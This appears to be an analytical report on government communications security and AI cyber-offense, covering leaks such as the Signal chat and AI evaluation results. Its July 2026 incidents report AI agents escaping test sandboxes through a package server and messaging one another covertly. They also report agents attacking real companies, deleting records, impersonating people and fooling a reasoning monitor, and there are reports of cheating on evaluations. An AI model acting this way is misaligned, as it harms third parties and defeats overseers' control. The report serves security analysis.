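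The inspector general found that Hegseth had broken the rules on both messaging and records. The Pentagon's claim that he was "totally exonerated", reported in TRT World's *Pentagon rejects watchdog finding that Hegseth exposed Yemen strike plans on Signal* (2025), is therefore wrong.

Every member's phone holds a readable copy of each message in a Signal group. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each of 19 phones has a 1% chance of containing spyware. The chance that at least one of them does is:

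1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%

The risk is far higher than for any single phone, and nobody in the group can check the other 18.

Deleting messages automatically reduces what a thief can later find on a phone, but it can also break the law on official records. TeleMessage offered officials a version of Signal that archived their messages, which solved the records problem but gathered many officials' messages in one place for an intruder to take. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser who had set up the Yemen chat, appeared in a press photograph using the app a few days before the breach of May 2025 became public. The company had advertised encryption from the phone to the customer's archive, but the security researcher Micah Lee examined its code and concluded that its server could read the messages. CISA later told users to stop using the product unless the company gave them instructions for making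 it safe. Public knowledge of this breach comes mainly from journalists and Lee, not from an official inquiry.

### The German air force's Webex call

On 19 February 2024 four German air force officers, including the air force chief, Ingo Gerhartz, held a call on Webex, a commercial conferencing service. They discussed how Ukraine might use Taurus cruise missiles if Germany supplied them, and whether the missiles could destroy the bridge between Russia and Crimea. On 1 March the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT published a 38-minute recording of the call.

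Germany's military counterintelligence service, which belongs to the defence ministry, investigated, so the ministry was examining its own officers and decided how much to publish. Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, announced the main finding on 5 March. One officer had joined the call over an unauthorised connection, by mobile phone or hotel Wi-Fi, from a hotel in Singapore, where he was attending an air show. Pistorius said that Russian intelligence had probably intercepted the call by chance while monitoring communications widely, and that the military's own systems remained secure. The ministry didn't publish the technical evidence for this, so outsiders can't tell whether the interception was by chance.

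The other three officers could have been recorded even if they had followed every rule, because a call can be intercepted through its least protected participant. The German military's use of Webex also leaked metadata. In May 2024 Zeit Online reported that outsiders could find links to thousands of the military's Webex meetings, along with the topics and times of some of them.

### Embassies on Moscow's internet

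A diplomat abroad may have to use an internet provider that the host government controls. In July 2025 Microsoft reported that a group within the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was spying on foreign embassies in Moscow with the help of local providers. According to The Record's *Microsoft*, a news report on the research, the group redirected embassy devices to a page like a hotel's Wi-Fi login and tricked users into installing malware disguised as antivirus software. The campaign had been running since at least 2024.

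As a private company, Microsoft had no investigative powers over Russian providers. It could observe the attacks on its customers' devices but could only infer what happened inside the providers' networks. It thought the FSB group was probably using the system Russia built for domestic wiretaps. It didn't see the intruders try to move from the first infected device to others, though the malware made that easier. In 2023, the security company ESET had described a very similar campaign in Belarus that affected at least four embassies, so embassies had some warning.

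Microsoft advised organisations in Russia to send all their traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a network they trust. The local provider can then see only that an embassy is communicating, and how much. The tunnel doesn't protect a personal laptop that a diplomat connects directly to the local network.

### Why officials leave secure channels

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), a companion to the Signal inquiry, summarises seven of the office's earlier reports on unapproved messaging. In many of these cases, staff had no approved tool that worked for the job they were trying to do. At a site in Romania that moved weapons to Ukraine, the Air Force hadn't given its people the equipment to communicate securely, so they used personal devices and commercial apps. When the pandemic sent staff home in 2020, some offices weren't ready,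 and employees used their own laptops and unauthorised video services.

Secure systems also work poorly for communicating with people outside the government. American regional commands have to talk to foreign partners who may not have compatible equipment or know how to use it. The Pentagon's chief information officer admitted that existing tools don't fully meet the commands' need to exchange even unclassified messages securely with coalition partners.

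Some people wrongly believe that an encrypted app is secure enough for any purpose. Others may want to hide messages from their own government. In an investigation of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, 4 of the director's 11 subordinates said there was a perception that the office used an app to avoid records and freedom-of-information rules.

Speed and convenience matter even to people with the best equipment. Phones aren't allowed in the defense secretary's office suite, so in February 2025 Hegseth's communications team ran a cable from his personal phone outside the suite to a screen and keyboard inside. He said he wanted to receive non-official messages more easily during the workday. Officials removed the system by late April, and the DoD Inspector General couldn't determine whether it had met security rules.

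Better tools would probably have prevented the problem in Romania, but not necessarily the Yemen chat. Hegseth spent that day in a secure room at his home, with an aide whose job was to connect him to other senior officials over classified systems. The app was an easy way to reach the whole group at once on a Saturday.

By September 2025 the Pentagon had not completed 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports. Nobody knows how common the practice is. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended a department-wide study, but the Pentagon's intelligence office said it couldn't do one because of limits on its authority and privacy concerns. It offered to add two questions to a survey planned for 2027. The inspector general lists the recommendation as open.

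### Do these cases matter for classified systems?

After a breach of this kind, officials often stress that the classified systems are safe, and as far as the public record shows, they are right. None of these inquiries found that anyone had broken an approved cipher machine or entered a classified network, and some of the attacks wouldn't work against a properly run classified network. For example, a hostile internet provider in Moscow can't read an embassy's traffic if all of it goes through two nested encrypted tunnels, and it can't easily redirect the embassy's devices.

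However, people carry information out of the network that protects it. Hegseth's strike times went over SIPRNet on a Friday evening and were on 19 phones by noon on Saturday. Anyone able to read one of those phones could have obtained Secret material without attacking SIPRNet. A defender who assumes that an adversary must break into the classified network will therefore overestimate the effort needed to obtain the secret.

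A breach of an unclassified system can also help a foreign service find insiders to recruit. Call records may show who works irregular hours at a communications centre and who keeps phoning a debt counsellor. John Walker began spying for the KGB after he walked into the Soviet embassy and volunteered, but a service with a phone carrier's records could look for people in his position and approach them.

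Classified and unclassified systems share some lines and suppliers too. Encrypted classified traffic can cross commercial networks, and an intruder in a carrier's main routers could record it in the hope of decrypting it later. There's no public evidence that Salt Typhoon did so. Microsoft also sells isolated cloud services for Secret and Top Secret data. The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the culture of the whole company, so the government has reason to ask how Microsoft protects the keys for those services, although the board's findings don't show that they have the same weaknesses.

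These cases don't show how often classified systems fail, because commercial email and phone networks have far more users and are much easier to reach. The inquiries didn't test the classified networks, so they also aren't evidence that those networks withstood attack.

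## Controlled experiments with AI attackers

Unlike an inquiry into a past attack, an experiment can repeat an attack many times to measure how often it succeeds and what it costs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models as attackers since 2023. The companies that build the models run similar tests, and some hire outside firms to do so.

The simplest tests are self-contained puzzles in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In other tests, the model has to find a flaw in real software. The most elaborate tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to cross in many steps. Testers usually limit the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in each attempt.

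### Isolated puzzles

AISI's puzzles test single skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of them into four levels, from 18 that a data analyst might solve to eight that usually need ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between Mythos Preview's two reported scores, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

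AISI also estimates a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025. That November, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year:

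2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the puzzles are now too easy to measure the best models. The longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The human times are also rough, because AISI timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and relied on estimates for the others.

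### Flaws in real software

Unlike a puzzle, which is designed to have a solution, real software may not contain a flaw that an attacker can use, and nobody can tell the model where to look.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the model's search for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The model had the source code and could direct up to 64 subordinate agents. OpenAI's security experts supervised it but could not give it ideas. It produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release. That took another 12 hours. The model produced an attack on the operating system in at most 12 hours, but that attack only works for someone who can already run programs on the machine.

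OpenAI also hired Irregular, a security company, to test the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some long simulated attacks. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already in use by July 2026.

| Test | What it contains | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
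| SRE-Bench | 262 programs to analyse without source code, four attempts each | 68.7% | 99.2% | OpenAI |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets inspired by OpenAI's internal software | 1 solved | 10 solved | OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real products | 34 solved | 86 solved | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 long, multi-stage attacks | 27% average success | 59% average success | Irregular |
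| Evasion tasks | Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% | Irregular |

Irregular sorted its real-product challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the "medium" challenges and 39% of the "hard" ones, so the labels did not reliably predict which challenges would be harder for the model. They were still somewhat informative, since neither model solved any of the seven "elite" challenges. A defender who judges an attack by how hard it looks to a person could similarly misjudge how hard it is for a model.

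Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's results, but the two tests differed. OpenAI's experts let the model work on one target for more than a day, with the source code and dozens of helpers. Irregular switched off the sandbox in its browser challenge, which normally separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so the attack GPT-6 Astra found there would not have been enough against an ordinary browser. "Hardened" also has no agreed definition. OpenAI's result matters for classified networks because they also run commercial operating systems and browsers, but an attacker would still have to reach those networks.

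Memorised answers can inflate these scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a set of 41 published flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI thinks part of that score came from training data. In one case the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. On that version, GPT-6 Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws.

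### Crossing a simulated network

AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and one full attempt costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Models have improved quickly on this range. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in three, according to AISI. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

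Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Six successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88% (95% confidence interval). We can be much more confident that these models can finish the range at all than in any comparison between them.

AISI also found that models got further with more tokens, and it expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million. An intelligence service could easily spend a thousand times $85 on a valuable target, so a published score is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a state could do on the same network.

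### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private computers, where the developer can't monitor or withdraw it. A spy agency might therefore prefer an open-weight model to a better one that an American company monitors.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on puzzles. On "The Last Ones" it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. A full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which didn't get as far.

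The research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, on 16 October 2026. This overlaps with AISI's range, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown since July. If open models keep to Epoch AI's lag, one should have matched the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview by about November. AISI cautioned that the past lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat such a large jump.

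AI attackers can already do some valuable work cheaply. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. An air-gapped network may stay exposed longer than a home computer, because somebody has to check each update and carry it across.

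### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 three organisations disclosed or discovered that models they were testing had attacked real targets. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test machines had no direct internet connection and could install software only through a package server that OpenAI ran. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server.

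OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May. The agents, which were meant to work separately, used the package server to leave one another messages. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance, and OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, 55 days after the agents first reached the internet.

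Like a cross-domain device on a classified network, the package server passed approved items through an otherwise closed boundary. The comparison is limited because cross-domain devices are tested much more strictly. But a flaw in the permitted connection can defeat either design, even if every other connection is closed.

The agents were also strangely persistent. They were searching for answers to their test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most already had the correct flag but kept attacking Hugging Face on the mistaken assumption that the scoring required more. OpenAI found that the continued attacks did not improve their scores. The CIA judged how much protection its websites needed by the value of the informants who used them. That reasoning is even less reliable against an agent that may keep attacking when it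 has nothing to gain.

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and added a fourth incident in a September assessment. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents covered seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

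In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An agency that gives an AI agent an account on a classified network would have the same problem if it relied on the agent's explanations to detect an insider threat.

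AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar discovery on 28 July, in runs where AISI had deliberately given its models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, but it said that several attempts had nearly succeeded.

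Simulated company networks have no volunteers to deceive or outside suppliers to compromise. On the real internet, models tried to do both without being told to. In effect, they attempted supply-chain compromises, the kind of attack that let Russia into US agencies through SolarWinds. They also found flaws in systems whose source code they had never seen. OpenAI concluded that the abilities measured in simulations apply in real settings. That conclusion is justified for commercial internet services like Hugging Face, but those services weren't built to protect classified messages from a state. The incidents also don't give a success rate, because they weren't designed as tests of real targets.

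### What the ranges leave out

AISI's published ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. They have no active defenders or security tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. They therefore leave out gaining access, which may be the hardest part of attacking an air-gapped embassy network, and the people who might interrupt the rest of the attack.

An invented example shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that leads someone to shut the attacker out. The chance of finishing without such an alarm is:

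0.95^32 ≈ 19%

A model that completes 60% of undefended attempts would then succeed only about 12% of the time. But an adversary that used it against 20 similar embassies would have a better than 90% chance of getting into at least one, if the outcomes were independent and no embassy warned the others. Cheap automated attempts make attacking many targets more practical.

Nobody has published the real alarm rate for a classified network. The closest evidence is the evasion scores in Irregular's tests, which barely changed between two models that differed greatly in other skills. Staffing may matter as much as alarms. In *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026), Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, warns that AI agents can probe continuously while defenders still depend largely on people to review alerts. Hugging Face, which caught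 the intruders, used its own AI agents to help its security team.

Models can also cheat, scoring well without carrying out the attack that testers meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Token limits, by contrast, make models look less capable than they are. AISI has also tried models on something closer to a working system. It reports that in a two-week exercise, its staff used models to search a copy of its own research platform and fixed several real problems. The staff were looking for mistakes to repair, so the exercise doesn't show whether an outside attacker could have found them unnoticed.

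None of these experiments includes an air gap, a cross-domain device or military communications equipment, and no published experiment appears to test a complete high-assurance design. The test of Mythos on classified systems was an authorised exercise that outsiders can't repeat. A more useful public experiment would start the model on an unclassified network, put a monitored cross-domain device between it and the target, and count how often defenders caught the model. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, which would cover part of this.

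Sandbox Bench gives some indirect evidence about cross-domain devices, because it includes programs that read incoming files and programs that control outgoing traffic. GPT-6 Astra defeated five of the 14 file readers and one of the three traffic controllers, while GPT-5.6 Sol defeated none. The model had the source code, and OpenAI doesn't rely on any of this software as its only barrier. Cross-domain devices should be stronger, but their filters also have to process untrusted files.

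A model's training data would contain little about unfamiliar military equipment, but SRE-Bench suggests that this offers little protection once an attacker has the equipment's software. GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of the benchmark's 262 test programs, which a model couldn't have memorised because they come from 19 programs that developers wrote privately. Midnight Blue's researchers did comparable work by hand when they recovered TETRA's secret ciphers from a radio they had bought. Military cipher equipment is much harder to obtain, but the Soviet Union probably got a KW-7 from the *Pueblo*.

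## Authorised tests of military and classified systems

A red team is a group of testers authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It usually works on a real system, with real users and real configuration mistakes, which AISI's simulated networks lack. A successful attack proves that at least one way in existed on that date, but a failed one proves much less, because the testers may have run out of time or been ordered to avoid the route an adversary would choose.

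Governments publish few of the results, since a list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is unusually informative about how attacks tended to succeed, but it doesn't name the weapons or describe their individual flaws, so readers can't tell whether anyone has fixed them. GAO illustrated some points with fictitious weapons and promised Congress a classified briefing on the details it left out.

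### Weapon systems before AI

GAO reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 of major weapon systems under development, a category that includes radios and satellites as well as aircraft and ships. Testers routinely found flaws that could have stopped a mission. OODA Loop (2018) reports that a two-person team got into one system within an hour and took full control within a day. Testers mostly used simple techniques, helped by poor password management and unencrypted communications.

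The defenders often didn't notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers forced one system to reboot, its operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. Another system's intrusion alarm correctly identified the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. An AI attacker that sets off many alarms could still succeed against defenders like these.

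Some defences held. One system kept out remote users but not insiders, according to Lygaas, a journalist who covered the GAO report.

GAO thought the known flaws were probably only a fraction of the total. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, while a determined adversary could spend years. The testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. They didn't look for counterfeit parts, and in one case they couldn't test the contractor's network, although the weapon system used it. Tests with those limits would miss many supply-chain compromises.

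Two teams working separately could give a rough idea of how much each one missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 3 in common. The second team has found 3 of the first team's 20, or 15%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, the total would be:

15 / 0.15 = 100

The real number of flaws would probably be higher, because both teams look for the easiest way in and so tend to find the same ones. An AI model could be useful as the second team if it searches differently from people.

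Many weapon programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. They pointed to the security controls they had installed. Others dismissed bad test results as unrealistic because the testers had been given inside information about the design. NSA and the test organisations replied that this information helps make up for testers having far less time and money than real adversaries. That is a good answer when the adversary is a major intelligence service, which might get the same information by theft or by taking captured equipment apart, but it is less convincing for a weaker attacker.

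### The Pentagon's annual findings and CISA's tests

The 2018 annual report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, said that tests were still finding flaws that threatened missions. In 2019, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* drew on nearly 40 assessments of military commands and services and more than 60 tests of equipment, and warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and the states they were supposed to imitate. DOT&E also carried out a special assessment of the communications that control nuclear weapons.

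The 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* was somewhat more encouraging. It summarised 49 assessments and found that "zero trust" could help protect critical missions, even where commands had adopted only part of it. A zero-trust network keeps checking users and devices after they log in, so an intruder who gets past the outer boundary can't move around freely. The benefit depended on well-trained defenders. DOT&E still lacked the people and resources to imitate a hostile state fully. In 2023 it combined intelligence specialists with red teams that began work before military exercises, and again found flaws that could degrade the missions of major commands.

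The latest edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), came out in March. It calls for significant and sustained investment in test facilities, partly so that testers can imitate adversaries' AI-enabled systems. It also reports that DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the set of systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations, would keep working under cyber attack. DOT&E has also shrunk since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 government staff, about half its previous size.

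These editions can't show whether military systems are getting safer, because the systems and the testers both change from year to year. But the testers' repeated complaints suggest that the results understate what a capable state could do.

CISA publishes more detail about some of its red-team work. In July 2024 it described an early 2023 test of an unnamed federal agency. The red team entered part of the network through a known flaw that the agency hadn't patched, and stayed undetected for months. It also used the agency's trusted connections to reach partner organisations. In an earlier CISA test, a large infrastructure operator never noticed the red team, but multifactor authentication kept the team out of one of the operator's most sensitive systems.

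### The Mythos test

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before release.

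Warner was describing an authorised test, but after the Economist quoted the remark, social media users turned it into a claim that NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats.

An unnamed US official gave a more cautious account on 23 June in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) points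 out that this account rests on a single anonymous source.

Warner had access to classified briefings and named his source, but he was repeating someone else's description to support a policy he wanted. The official's version is more precise, but outsiders can't check how much the official knew. The two accounts may also be compatible, since Mythos could have found the flaws in hours and it or the human testers could have used them later. The official didn't say that anyone had tried to exploit the flaws and failed.

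It is therefore reasonable to believe that Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in some classified systems. A break-in is also plausible, since Mythos Preview could cross AISI's undefended simulated network, but the public evidence doesn't establish that one happened. "Almost all" is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems the agencies tested, or whether a "system" was a whole network or a single program. Neither account mentions cipher machines or cross-domain devices.

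The accounts don't make clear who ran the test. The Associated Press describes Anthropic and the intelligence agencies as partners, while Straight Arrow reports that the NSA used the model as its own tool.

### What the test could mean for an outside attacker

Much depends on where Mythos started. Classified networks aren't supposed to be reachable from the internet, so the testers probably gave the model a connection to the systems or a copy of them. If it started inside, the test shows what could happen after an insider or an infected drive had already crossed the air gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of getting in, and that AI raises the chance of taking over the network from there from 30% to 90%. The overall chance of success rises from:

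0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% to 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%

The danger triples, but the boundary still stops 98 attempts in 100. No public evidence suggests that Mythos instead started outside the boundary and crossed it without help. If it did, the first number would also be wrong, and isolation would protect systems much less than governments assume.

It is also unclear whether the systems were live. A break-in to a live network would show that its alarms and staff had failed to stop the attack, unless the testers had told staff not to intervene. A test on a copy can reveal flaws in the software, but it provides little evidence of whether defenders would have caught an intruder. The agencies had good reason to use copies. GAO found that some weapon programmes had avoided testing for fear of interfering with operations, and an AI agent may be harder to restrain than a human tester.

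The testers may have given Mythos the systems' source code. An outside attacker would have to steal the code or work without it, so an attack could take days or weeks instead of hours. Lacking the source code would matter less for the commercial and open-source software on classified networks, because anyone can obtain a copy and study it beforehand. Secrecy would protect specialised government software more, though OpenAI's tests suggest that a strong model can often understand a program without its source code.

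How much humans helped matters mainly because it affects who could repeat the attack. If NSA's experts chose the targets and combined Mythos with their own tools, an attacker would need similar experts. Russia and China have them, but most criminal groups and smaller states don't. If the model did nearly everything alone, the main barrier is access to a comparable model, which becomes easier to get as open-weight models improve.

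The difference between hours and weeks that Warner describes may matter less to a patient adversary than it seems. A state willing to spend two years on an embassy network gains little by saving three weeks. Speed matters more when the attacker is short of skilled people, because the same staff can attack more networks, or when the attacker has to finish before someone notices the intrusion or fixes the flaw.

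### Project Glasswing and access for defenders

The test took place through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to secure important software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected companies and agencies so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that Mythos uncovered thousands of critical bugs within weeks. Classified networks should benefit from the resulting fixes to the commercial software they run, but only after those fixes are installed.

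The government's own access was erratic. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA received full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June and still lacked clear guidance from the White House a week later. On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the restrictions had affected NSA too. Britain's AISI also lost access but was testing Mythos 5 again by late July.

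More than 100 security experts asked the administration to lift the order. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and argued that the order took a tool away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. If other models are nearly as good, defenders can use those instead, which partly weakens the experts' argument. But an agency halfway through checking its software loses time when it has to switch models, and the order did not slow foreign developers.

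By August NSA had a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing new models, and a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). An executive order signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developers agree. A month may be enough to find many flaws in classified systems, but probably not to repair them.

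### From discovery to repair

Randy Resnick, who leads the Pentagon's zero-trust work, has said that when a red team attacks first and defenders make repairs afterwards, the repairs often don't begin for nine months or more. The figure appears without supporting data in *TechNet Cyber 2025 What You Missed*, conference notes from the technology vendor Carahsoft. Resnick's office brought in "purple teams", in which attackers and defenders work together and fix problems during the test.

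Other public data on repairs are incomplete. In CISA's 2023 test, the red team promptly told the agency about the flaw it had used, but the agency still took more than two weeks to install an existing patch. GAO described a weapon system whose developers had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, so the next testers used the remaining flaws to take control. No agency has published how many of the flaws that Mythos found in classified systems have been fixed, or how long the repairs took.

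Approved systems change slowly because officials approve a particular configuration, and a significant change may need new testing. Updates also take time to cross the air gap. The government may depend on a contractor to change proprietary software, and a military headquarters can't always switch off a network while technicians work on it. These precautions make sense, but together they give an attacker more time.

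AI makes the delay more dangerous. If open-weight models keep to AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months and a repair takes nine months, an attacker could download a model able to find the flaw two to five months before the repair is finished. AI can also find flaws faster than people can fix them. A team that can safely repair 20 flaws a month would need ten months to fix 200, even if a model found them all in an afternoon. The team would have to fix the most dangerous ones first and perhaps isolate some of the systems still awaiting repair.

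### The NSA outage

Hasty repairs can also disable a secure network. On 17 November 2026, NSANet, which NSA employees use to share classified information with each other, began to fail. The agency closed its headquarters to most staff by that evening and staggered arrivals the next day because logging in put the most strain on the network. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

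Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Some systems did not come back up as expected after staff patched them. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that multiple sources gave the same explanation. An isolated classified network can therefore contain the same flawed software as a public website, and it can fail when administrators patch that software.

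Clayton told Congress that the NSA outage and other recent failures, at companies including Microsoft, were separate and weren't a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Senator Chuck Schumer wanted a dedicated red team to challenge that assumption and report by 1 December. The request was sensible even if Clayton was right, because German investigators kept accepting innocent explanations while the Allies were reading Enigma messages. But Clayton's account is specific and fits the way the systems failed, and no public evidence contradicts it.

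The link to AI is weaker. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes organisations racing to patch flaws that AI has found and causing new glitches in the process. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on the second day of the NSA outage it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the PHP flaw.

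Finding more flaws will probably mean more outages. If an agency installs 100 patches a year and each has a 1% chance of bringing down an important system, it should expect about one outage a year. With 500 patches it should expect about five, unless it tests each one more carefully, which would leave the flaws open for longer. The agency could reduce the risk by trying each patch on a copy of the network, updating a few machines at a time, and keeping a quick way to undo the change.

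NSA seems to have coped fairly well. Sources told Matishak that the outage didn't harm intelligence work on the Middle East at the agency's Georgia site or its support for President Trump's trip to Asia. An embassy with one classified connection and a small technical staff might have had a harder time, and its diplomats might have turned to Signal.

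## Observed AI-assisted intrusions into governments

Attackers have used AI in operations against governments since at least 2025, but outsiders see only parts of what the AI did. A model's developer can read the attackers' requests on its own servers, a security company may find logs that an attacker left exposed, and officials may recognise the traces of a known tool.

One early case was LAMEHUG, malware aimed at Ukrainian officials that used a language model to write its commands. Ukraine's computer emergency team described it in July 2025. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, LAMEHUG showed no meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication. CSIS thought it mattered mainly as a sign that states were experimenting with AI to speed up their operations.

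### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, including into government agencies, but didn't name the victims or specify whether any of the networks were classified.

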